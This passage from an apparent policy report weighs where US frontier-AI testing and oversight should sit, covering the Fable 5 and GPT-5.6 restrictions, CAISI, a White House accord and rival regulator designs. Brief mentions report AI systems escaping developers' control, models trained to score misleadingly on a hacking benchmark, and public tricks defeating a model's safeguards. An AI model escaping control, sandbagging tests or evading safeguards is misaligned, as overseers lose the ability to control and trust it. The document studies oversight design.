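*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. In early July the model was on hold while OpenAI held daily technical talks with officials. OpenAI could not see what Anthropic and the White House were discussing, so it had little guidance on what would satisfy officials. It released the model on July 9 after working closely with the government, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini,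 2026). Google also gave the government one of its cyber models before release that month.

There is no public sign that OpenAI received an export control letter, and officials may not have needed to send one. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the June order's process. The process is formally voluntary, but a company that had watched Fable 5 disappear had good reason to treat it as compulsory. Drug companies similarly drop products they expect the FDA to refuse, although they can usually find out what evidence the FDA wants.

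The treatment of OpenAI is some evidence that officials weren't simply punishing Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon. Hostility may still have made the response to Anthropic harsher, since OpenAI never had to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

### A framework only for participants

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 4 they went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies that weren't invited still didn't know what was in it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' worry that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start, since the framework affects who gets early access to powerful models. Chris McGuire of the Council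 on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News checked. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the White House cyber office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

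The order classifies only the hacking benchmark, but the White House chose to keep the framework private as well. There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret, because attackers could learn from it and developers could train their models to do misleadingly badly or well on it. The NSA's part in the scheme also helps explain why the benchmark is classified. The framework, however, is mostly supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the terms of access, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use those.

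In June the White House also told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on the Wall Street Journal. Members of Congress began asking about the pause in August, and it was still in force in November.

The halt does not cover everything the center publishes. NIST's page lists the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. In early December NIST also listed the center's draft guide on evaluating "uplift," meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. The draft is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. People can therefore read about the center's methods and its assessment of at least one recent Chinese model, but not its current assessment of American ones. This might just reflect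 confidentiality, since anyone can download GLM-5.2, while American companies share unreleased models with the center. But the center published findings about American models in 2024 under the same kind of voluntary agreement.

### The move toward the White House

In the fall of 2026 the White House began to take more direct control of the center. Reuters relayed a report that the three senior officials due to move there would answer to Michael Kratsios, head of the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier, so Commerce had already given up some of its control. The White House said coordination problems with Commerce showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where officials made decisions about AI.

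Critics who fear for the center's independence told ABC News that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she wanted nonpartisan experts to do this work. Supporters of the move think being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

The critics are right about the danger, but the center already had little independence to lose. Its staff still formally answered to Commerce when the White House removed Burns and when officials stopped the reports. The supporters are also right that in June the center had good testers but little influence. If its leaders had been working for Kratsios or Cairncross, someone taking part in the decisions might at least have had the test results. By early November, though, the promised benefits had not arrived. The budget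 was still $10 million, and the center still had no permanent director.

Both sides could be right. A tester who works near the president's advisers may influence more decisions but convince fewer outsiders, who can't tell which findings the advisers changed. Publishing the tester's findings would help. Informal reporting lines make the problem worse, because a committee investigating a suppressed finding would first have to work out who had been in charge.

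### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing," and as of early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them. By then he had created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which includes Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

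The accord gained some deadlines on December 3. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards they will be audited against are due. They could choose firms that they expect to be lenient, and those firms could then help argue for lenient standards. The auditors will also depend on the companies for their fees, as Boeing's authorized representatives depend on Boeing for their salaries. An outside firm has other clients, so it should be somewhat harder to pressure than an employee. It would be harder still if a government office approved the choice of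 auditor, as the FAA now approves Boeing's representatives, and received the full report.

The accord got six powerful competitors to accept the same dates within about two months, which Congress could not have done. That is an advantage of running oversight from the White House, but a later president, or the same one, could drop the arrangement just as quickly.

### Britain and the European Union

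Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest foreign equivalent of CAISI. It can't order companies to do anything, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants the AI industry to grow. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, survived a change of government in 2024, and dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025, four months before the American center did.

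The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission's digital policy directorate, enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, and requires the developers of such models to assess and reduce those risks. It set August 2, 2026, as the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers over these developers. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

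| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Science and technology ministry | European Commission |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | Roughly $80–90 million | No comparable figure; about €46.5 million to start |
| Staff | Less than a third of Britain's | More than three times CAISSI's | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work |
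| Power to stop a release | None | None | Yes, through the Commission |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | The Commission can demand it |
| Main publications | Methods and assessments of Chinese models; few recent findings on American ones | Test results, research and free testing software | Guidelines and a code of practice |

The British institute seems to be doing the same job as CAISI more visibly. Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. This probably exaggerates the difference, because CAISI may have reported flaws privately or in classified form, and its ChatGPT Agent work shows that it could find serious ones. But the British institute has several times as many staff, so it should find more, and outsiders can credit either agency only for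 the work they can see.

The institute is also close to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. A tester can apparently have links to the country's leader and intelligence services and still publish. So CAISSI need not stop publishing because it has moved closer to the White House, although in the American case silence came first.

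Most of the companies Britain tests, however, are American. When a British official reports a flaw in GPT-5.6, the criticism falls on a foreign company and does little harm to the ministry's hopes for British industry. An American official who reports the same flaw embarrasses a company that the commerce secretary is supposed to help. Britain's experience is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a ministry focused on economic growth can house a safety tester.

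Europe's AI Act shows what legal powers might add to oversight, but there is very little record to judge them by. Before August 2026 the AI Office mainly wrote guidance and negotiated a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The act still applies to Meta, whereas a company that turned down CAISI's testers that year faced no legal consequence. But the AI Office, like the old Atomic Energy Commission, has a duty to promote the technology it polices, and it has never had to decide whether to block a model that European businesses badly want. Its staff count also overstates its capacity for oversight, because many of its staff work on research funding and industrial policy.

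### What the center's location explains

Most of the testing center's problems in 2026 came from the administration in office and the lack of legal protection, and they probably would have happened in any department. If the center had opened in the Energy Department in 2023, no statute would have protected it there either, so the White House could still have removed its director after four days and stopped its reports. Trump would still have heard about Fable 5 from Bessent.

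The center might have had more money at Energy, where $10 million is tiny next to the budgets of the weapons laboratories. But offices in Commerce can be well funded too, since Congress gave the export bureau a large increase for 2026. Congress gave AI testing no such increase, and it might have been no more generous to a center in another department. Lack of money explains much of the gap with Britain in staff and findings, but it can't explain the halt in publishing, because posting a finished report costs almost nothing.

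The lack of legal powers explains why the government handled Fable 5 so clumsily. Officials who wanted to stop a release had no law written for that purpose, so they used export law, which put Lutnick in charge. This is the clearest effect of placement in the episode, but it came from the export bureau's powers rather than the testers' place in NIST. The testers' lack of powers doesn't by itself explain why officials ignored them, since the British institute has no powers either and British officials seem to listen to it.

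Commerce's influence is easiest to see in the center's official purpose, which includes serving as industry's contact and opposing foreign regulation. These duties suit a department that promotes American business and would look odd at Energy or the NSA. Yet the center had neither duty during its first year and a half at Commerce, so the department's business focus seems to have made the change easy but not inevitable.

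NIST may have had a less visible influence on how the center's staff work. It has long let outsiders criticize its drafts. In December 2026, while its reports on American models were still on hold, the center was asking the public to criticize its methods for measuring uplift, which an office inside the NSA would have been much less likely to do.

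## Proposals for a permanent home, tested against the evidence

Any AI bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will expire when the new Congress takes over, so supporters of a permanent home for AI oversight will have to reintroduce their bills. The new Congress will be more receptive, since Democrats wrote or co-wrote all three of the leading bills and will hold majorities in both houses. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counted 256 House seats for the Democrats to 169 for the Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a new regulator will need Republican votes and, in practice, President Trump's signature.

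Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). There are far fewer serious options for which agency should oversee AI. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for AI law. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) identified federal testing as the main feature. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to ask how CAISSI's mission has changed and whether it still has enough staff and independence.

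### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to shield a regulator from the president by putting it under a commission whose members he could fire only for neglect or misconduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was the classic example. In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them didn't fit his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the firings by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision that had protected commissioners.

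The majority based its ruling on three powers of the FTC: writing rules with the force of law, investigating companies and deciding cases against them, and suing them in court. It held that these are executive powers, so the president must be able to remove whoever uses them. The same would be true of an AI regulator that set binding standards, blocked models or fined developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the decision likely applies to other commissions with such powers.

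The Court left open possible exceptions for the Federal Reserve, because of its history, and for offices whose powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature," a phrase the majority took from a 1976 case. An office that measured AI models and reported to Congress, but couldn't punish anyone, might still be able to have a director whom the president can't fire. The Government Accountability Office already works for Congress in roughly this way. None of the leading bills proposes such an office for AI, and the Court didn't decide whether it would be allowed, but the possibility is a good reason to consider separating measurement from enforcement.

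Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another. He surveys the possible supervisors by expertise and fit instead, and finds a drawback in each:

- The SEC knows how to supervise private regulators, but it can't judge cyber or biological threats and lacks the cleared staff and facilities to try.
- The FTC and the Federal Communications Commission have political baggage and settled cultures that don't suit AI.
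- The Energy Department has no regulatory culture and would see every question in terms of energy.
- The Treasury is too far from the technology.
- The Commerce Department leans toward industry.
- Committees of several agencies are cumbersome.
- A new agency would have the cleanest slate but would be the hardest to get through Congress.

He settles on Commerce, partly because CAISI's experts are already there and partly because he thinks any agency will now follow the party in power.

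Thomas is right that the president can now control any of these bodies, but he goes too far in treating them as equally political. In the cabinet's dispute over Megaspeed and Nvidia's chips, only Commerce held back. An agency outside Commerce would still answer to Trump, but it wouldn't also need a commerce secretary's approval. The ruling didn't settle how far Congress can protect the scientists below an agency's leaders, and the studies of government forecasters suggest that professional standards can keep such people honest.

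### A permanent center or a new regulator in Commerce

The smallest change would be to keep the testing center in NIST and write it into law, as the House bill that advanced in June would do. Its sponsor is Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican (Roll Call). The bill would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation," which would be the office's fourth name (House Science Committee, 2026).

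Before the second name change, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argued for a permanent center. According to the paper, voluntary testing gives companies a commercial reason to build safer models, because it lets customers compare products, and rushing out untested models scares buyers away. The center had already shown some willingness to embarrass an American developer when it reported in November 2024 that publicly known tricks got past the safeguards on an Anthropic model.

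A law that merely made the center permanent would not have stopped the White House in 2026 from removing the center's director after four days or pausing its reports. Congress could also require the center to publish and give it a reliable budget. That would help a good deal, but the center would still see only the models that companies chose to share.

The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would add legal power, but they differ in who does the tests and what happens after them.

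Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and CAISSI could limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license for each release, but private organizations would check the models. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on private organizations for checks and sets no binding federal safety standards. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Rep. Celeste Maloy of Utah.

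The evidence favors SAFE's approach to testing, because a regulator that depends on what a company tells it can miss a danger, as the FAA did with MCAS. An evaluator who works inside the company is more likely to hear about a bad result. But she also socializes with the people she is judging, and Kwak thinks this kind of contact leads regulators to share an industry's outlook. Moving evaluators between companies every year or so would reduce that risk, though they would know each company's systems less well.

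The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows what a purpose-built emergency power might look like. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of misuse or loss of control. The secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it and, if the company asked, justify the order at a hearing. A provisional order would last 45 days, which is longer than the eighteen days that the June restrictions on Anthropic lasted. But Lutnick would have had to explain in writing how Fable 5 could plausibly cause harm on that scale, and no other official could have restricted the model on those grounds by another route.

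The office that would run this system looked weak for the powers it would hold. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill established an under secretary for AI security in one line of its definitions. The secretary could appoint this official without Senate confirmation. The bill gave the office 180 days to write three sets of rules but authorized no money for it. An earlier draft had authorized $100 million a year for three years and let the testing center pay experts above the normal government scale.

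The Megaspeed episode is the best argument against putting any of these powers under the commerce secretary. Supporters of the Commerce bills could fairly reply that the episode involved a particular secretary and that starting elsewhere would waste CAISSI's expertise. Congress could keep the expertise and reduce the risk by having the head of the AI office make release decisions by a deadline and publish the reasons, and by letting the secretary overrule those decisions only in writing.

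SAFE also has a timing problem, because most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If it became law in July 2027, the delayed parts would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. Legislators should therefore design the office without assuming who will be president or secretary.

### A national AI laboratory

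The government could also hire the testers through a laboratory that it pays for but doesn't run. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that Commerce sponsor a federally funded research and development center. A university, company or nonprofit manages such a center under a long-term contract with an agency, as Caltech manages the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.

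The attraction of a laboratory outside the civil service is that it could pay researchers more than CAISSI can. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers earn five times as much or more. The laboratory could also offer the freedom to publish, which many researchers in industry lack. The federation estimates that a small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. As an example of a full version, it gives the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

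Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up. Commerce's cybersecurity center took 17 months just to get from its first public notice in April 2013 to a signed contract. The federation also acknowledges that some sponsors have micromanaged their laboratories and some laboratories have drifted into work outside their mission.

The laboratory's mission is a bigger concern, because it combines looking for security risks in AI models with helping to promote American AI exports and supporting trade negotiations. That would recreate the dual mandate that caused so much trouble at the Atomic Energy Commission, and Biber's research suggests that the job that is harder to measure would suffer. The federation presumably included exports to appeal to an administration that cares about them. The technical case for the laboratory doesn't depend on the export work, which could stay with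 the department's trade officials.

A laboratory can't order a company to do anything, so it could take over measurement but not replace a regulator. It would also depend on Commerce for its contract. If the department could stop it from publishing, better pay would improve its findings, but nobody outside the government could read them.

### The Energy Department and the security agencies

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would have the Energy Department test AI models. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before deploying them or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress.

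Energy's weapons laboratories are well equipped for such tests, but Thomas objects that the department lacks a regulatory culture. This is a little unfair, since the department sets binding efficiency standards for appliances, but that work is poor preparation for telling a company that it can't release its main product. Energy also partners with several leading AI developers on the Genesis Mission, a program it has run since late 2025 to speed up science with AI. Officials who need those companies' models for their own research might hesitate to offend them.

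The Hawley-Blumenthal approach works best if the Department of Energy tests models and another body makes the decisions. The department's laboratories could test for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers without becoming responsible for the release of every model. This would also give the government a second group of testers who could contradict the first.

The case for the NSA rests mainly on the role that the June executive order gave its director. None of the three leading bills would put a security agency in charge. Even the senators who wanted an office devoted to extreme security threats chose Commerce. Their December 2024 bill, described in MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Seeks to Create AI Safety Review Office in Commerce*, had sponsors from both parties and would have put an under secretary nominated by the White House in charge of the office.

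In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy make the best argument for a larger security role. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so they know both sides of that uneasy partnership. They point out that any body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It would also discover capabilities that the government needs to know about before its enemies do. But they don't want the tester to become a branch of the intelligence agencies. They propose that a small group of officials with security clearances share what they know about threats to help the testers design better tests, but not write the tests themselves.

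They would also sort the findings into three levels from the first day: public ratings, details that only the developer sees, and classified details of what a model can do. They expect the classified part to grow if no such limits are set. The case of the random-number standard supports keeping security officials in an advisory role, since the damage would have been smaller if NIST had written the method itself after hearing the NSA's advice.

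### A new independent agency

A new agency would have no industry to promote and no cabinet secretary above it. Hawley and Blumenthal called for an independent licensing body in 2023, before favoring the Department of Energy instead. Supporters hope a new agency would attract people who want to work on AI safety.

*Slaughter* weakens the case for a new agency because the president could now fire its leaders for any reason. Thomas adds that the agency could take years to open, but the delay may be shorter than he thinks. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it started work a year later, largely because it took over staff and duties from older regulators. An AI agency could similarly start with CAISI's staff.

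The bureau's later history is less encouraging. The Supreme Court removed its director's protection from dismissal in 2020, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ordered its staff to stop most of their work. By then the bureau had operated for well over a decade and returned billions of dollars to consumers, and a young AI agency would have fewer supporters to defend it.

Being part of a department gives an unpopular office some protection, but it also lets more officials interfere. With a new agency, people would know whom to blame if a model's release stalled, and a president who wanted a different decision would have to pressure the agency's leaders or replace them. A determined president could still do so, as the firing of the NSA's director showed, but the interference might be harder to hide.

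### A FINRA for AI

The most popular idea among AI companies is a self-regulatory organization modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Thomas proposed one in April 2026, and Google published its own version in June. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Under that plan, the organization would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan.

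Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit frontier models about 30 days before release. Independent experts on the board would oversee testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with help from government laboratories. Participation would be voluntary until the tests were shown to work, and could then become a condition of selling a model in the United States. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like licensing, preferred it to direct regulation (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

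Nearly every company that the regulator would police likes the plan, which would have made Stigler suspicious. The companies have an innocent reason to like it, because they had just lived through the improvised restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. But FINRA's record gives some grounds for worry. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG, a consulting firm, found that FINRA labeled no firm "restricted" in the first year it could do so, although SLCG identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, so it isn't neutral, and leniency in one program doesn't prove that FINRA is lenient overall.

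Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objected to the voluntary start and asked for a clear schedule for making the system compulsory. Thomas's version would avoid this problem by making membership mandatory from the beginning. Thomas also offers the most detailed reply to the charge of capture.

His board would have two or three more independent members than industry members, like FINRA's, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the organization, so no developer could threaten to withhold its share. If those companies sold $300 billion of computing in a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $300 million, thirty times CAISSI's regular budget. The government supervisor could require the organization to write a rule on a particular danger, and could write the rule itself if the organization didn't produce a good one.

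The levy is an improvement on fees from developers, but the board is less convincing. If FINRA's ten industry governors vote together, they need only two of the twelve public ones for a majority. Thomas would also require most of the industry governors to approve each new independent governor. He wants people whom the industry respects, but this rule would let companies keep out anyone they found too strict. If three independent seats stayed empty while the two sides argued, the industry governors would outnumber the rest by ten to nine. A statute could prevent this by keeping departing governors in place until their successors arrived, or by letting the supervisor fill a vacancy after 60 days.

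Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same flexible hiring and industry funding, but he doubts it would ever pay civil servants $1 million a year, his estimate for a good AI engineer. He is probably right that Congress wouldn't pay that much, since a hundred such engineers would use up the entire $100 million a year in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. But that draft allowed pay above the normal scale, and a regulator doesn't need to match the companies' highest salaries to hire people who want public service or the freedom to publish.

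Bloomberg's July report did not specify what tests Bessent's plan would require, who would pay for them or what exactly the SEC would do. The administration has since turned to the September accord and its outside auditors, and none of the three leading bills in Congress gives the SEC a role. Thomas thinks the president could still start a voluntary version of the plan under the Defense Production Act.

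### Can a private body hold this much power?

In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional. The Constitution requires the president, usually with the Senate's consent, to appoint the officers who carry out federal law, though Congress can let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint lower-ranking ones. FINRA's staff investigate and punish brokers under federal law, yet none of them was appointed in either way. Morgan writes as an advocate, since he works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made the same argument in a court case against the SEC. Courts have generally let private bodies help with regulation as long as a public agency has the final say.

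That condition has changed self-regulation in finance over time, as *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, describes. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. Gaps became apparent, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power to approve or change many more of the exchanges' rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker through its fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Each step increased both federal control and the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

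This is a serious problem for Thomas, who says that the president could not remove the members of a private board. If the board can punish companies on its own authority, courts may decide that it holds executive power, and under *Slaughter* the president would then need the power to fire its members. If the board is lawful because a government supervisor can overrule it, a president who controls the supervisor can still control the decisions he cares about most. Thomas would limit the supervisor to certain subjects, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes. Those limits would slow political interference, but a new federal agency could have them too.

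### Dividing the work

Frazier proposes several smaller private bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject. One for hacking might answer to CISA, and one for biology to the health department. CAISSI would set minimum standards for all of them, while government agencies would keep the power to punish a company or block a model. The plan matches each danger with people who understand it, but it would work less well for a model that escapes its developer's control, because no existing agency specializes in that. A developer releasing one general-purpose model might also have to satisfy four or five bodies, any of which could assume that another was doing the difficult checks.

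Nguyen and colleagues divide the work by function instead. They want to separate three jobs:

- Deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, which only money from outside the industry should pay for.
- Building shared testing tools, which AI companies could fund through an engineering group such as MLCommons.
- Evaluating the models, which trusted outside institutions would do. Their example pairs RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

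Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that pay for their own evaluations to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Their plan would let companies pay for equipment without paying for verdicts. Companies would commit money and access for several years at a time, including access to models they use only internally, so they couldn't withdraw either after a bad result. The plan would also certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model on one day, which makes sense for a product that changes every few weeks.

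Their design handles capture better than most, but they don't specify who could stop a release. RAND depends heavily on government contracts, so it might find it hard to contradict the Pentagon. Three separate groups would also have to cooperate on every model, and Carrigan found that agencies can lose this kind of coordination when they are split up. The plan would work best attached to a regulator that received every result and had to respond to each one publicly.

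The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers are a cruder way of dividing the work. In the July version, only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would have to hire one. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. But each company would choose and pay its own verifier, so a strict one might lose customers. The bill partly addresses this problem by having the Government Accountability Office report each year on the verifiers' independence. Having the regulator assign verifiers would be a better safeguard. Schiff, whose own bill also relies on outside checkers, wrote in September that "truly independent" monitors inside the companies were among the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

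### How the candidates compare

The scores below are judgments about how well each body would probably perform in its first five years. The word in brackets shows how strong the evidence for that score is.

| Candidate | Rigor | Resistance to capture | Public legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing center in NIST, made permanent | Medium: finds serious flaws, but has few staff and no right to see models (fair) | Medium: NIST's scientists once outlasted a commerce secretary, but access depends on companies' goodwill (weak) | High: NIST lets outsiders attack its work, and both parties trust NOAA, a similar agency (fair) |
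| New regulator elsewhere in Commerce | Medium: evaluators inside companies could learn what the FAA missed, but the idea is untested (weak) | Low: Commerce held back over Megaspeed when other departments wanted to act (fair) | Medium: a statute could require reasons and appeals, which the June letter lacked (weak) |
| Commerce-sponsored laboratory | High, for measurement only: could hire experts that CAISSI can't afford (weak) | Medium: outside managers, but a duty to promote exports (weak) | Medium: Americans prefer independent experts as testers (weak) |
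| NSA | High for hacking, unproven for other dangers (fair) | Medium: needs little from AI companies, but may want to keep flaws for spying (fair) | Low: as many Americans distrust it as trust it, and allies rejected its ciphers (strong) |
| Energy Department | Medium: experienced in classified science, but not in judging commercial software (weak) | Medium: no duty to sell AI, but developers are its research partners (weak) | Unknown: the main polls leave it out |
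| New independent agency | Low at first: the Interstate Commerce Commission struggled for decades (weak) | Medium: no trade mission, but a handful of rich companies to face alone (weak) | Medium: opinion of the Federal Reserve has been fairly steady (weak) |
| FINRA-style body under the SEC | Medium: could pay well, but critics call FINRA lenient (weak) | Low: industry fills nearly half the board, and Boeing's representatives show the danger of divided loyalty (fair) | Medium: about half of Americans want companies to share rules, but allies may not accept them (weak) |
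| Licensed private verifiers | Medium: could specialize, but would vary in quality (weak) | Low: developers choose and pay them, as banks did with credit-rating agencies (fair) | Medium: Americans prefer independent experts as testers (weak) |

Only the NSA's low score for legitimacy rests on strong evidence, because pollsters have asked about the agency by name and foreign experts have acted on their distrust of it. Most of the other scores depend on analogies or single cases, so a one-grade difference should carry little weight. Small changes in the law would also alter several scores. If the regulator assigned verifiers and paid them from a levy, the verifiers' resistance to capture would probably rise to medium. If Congress gave NIST's center the right to see models before release, its rigor would improve, though companies might then treat its scientists more like police.
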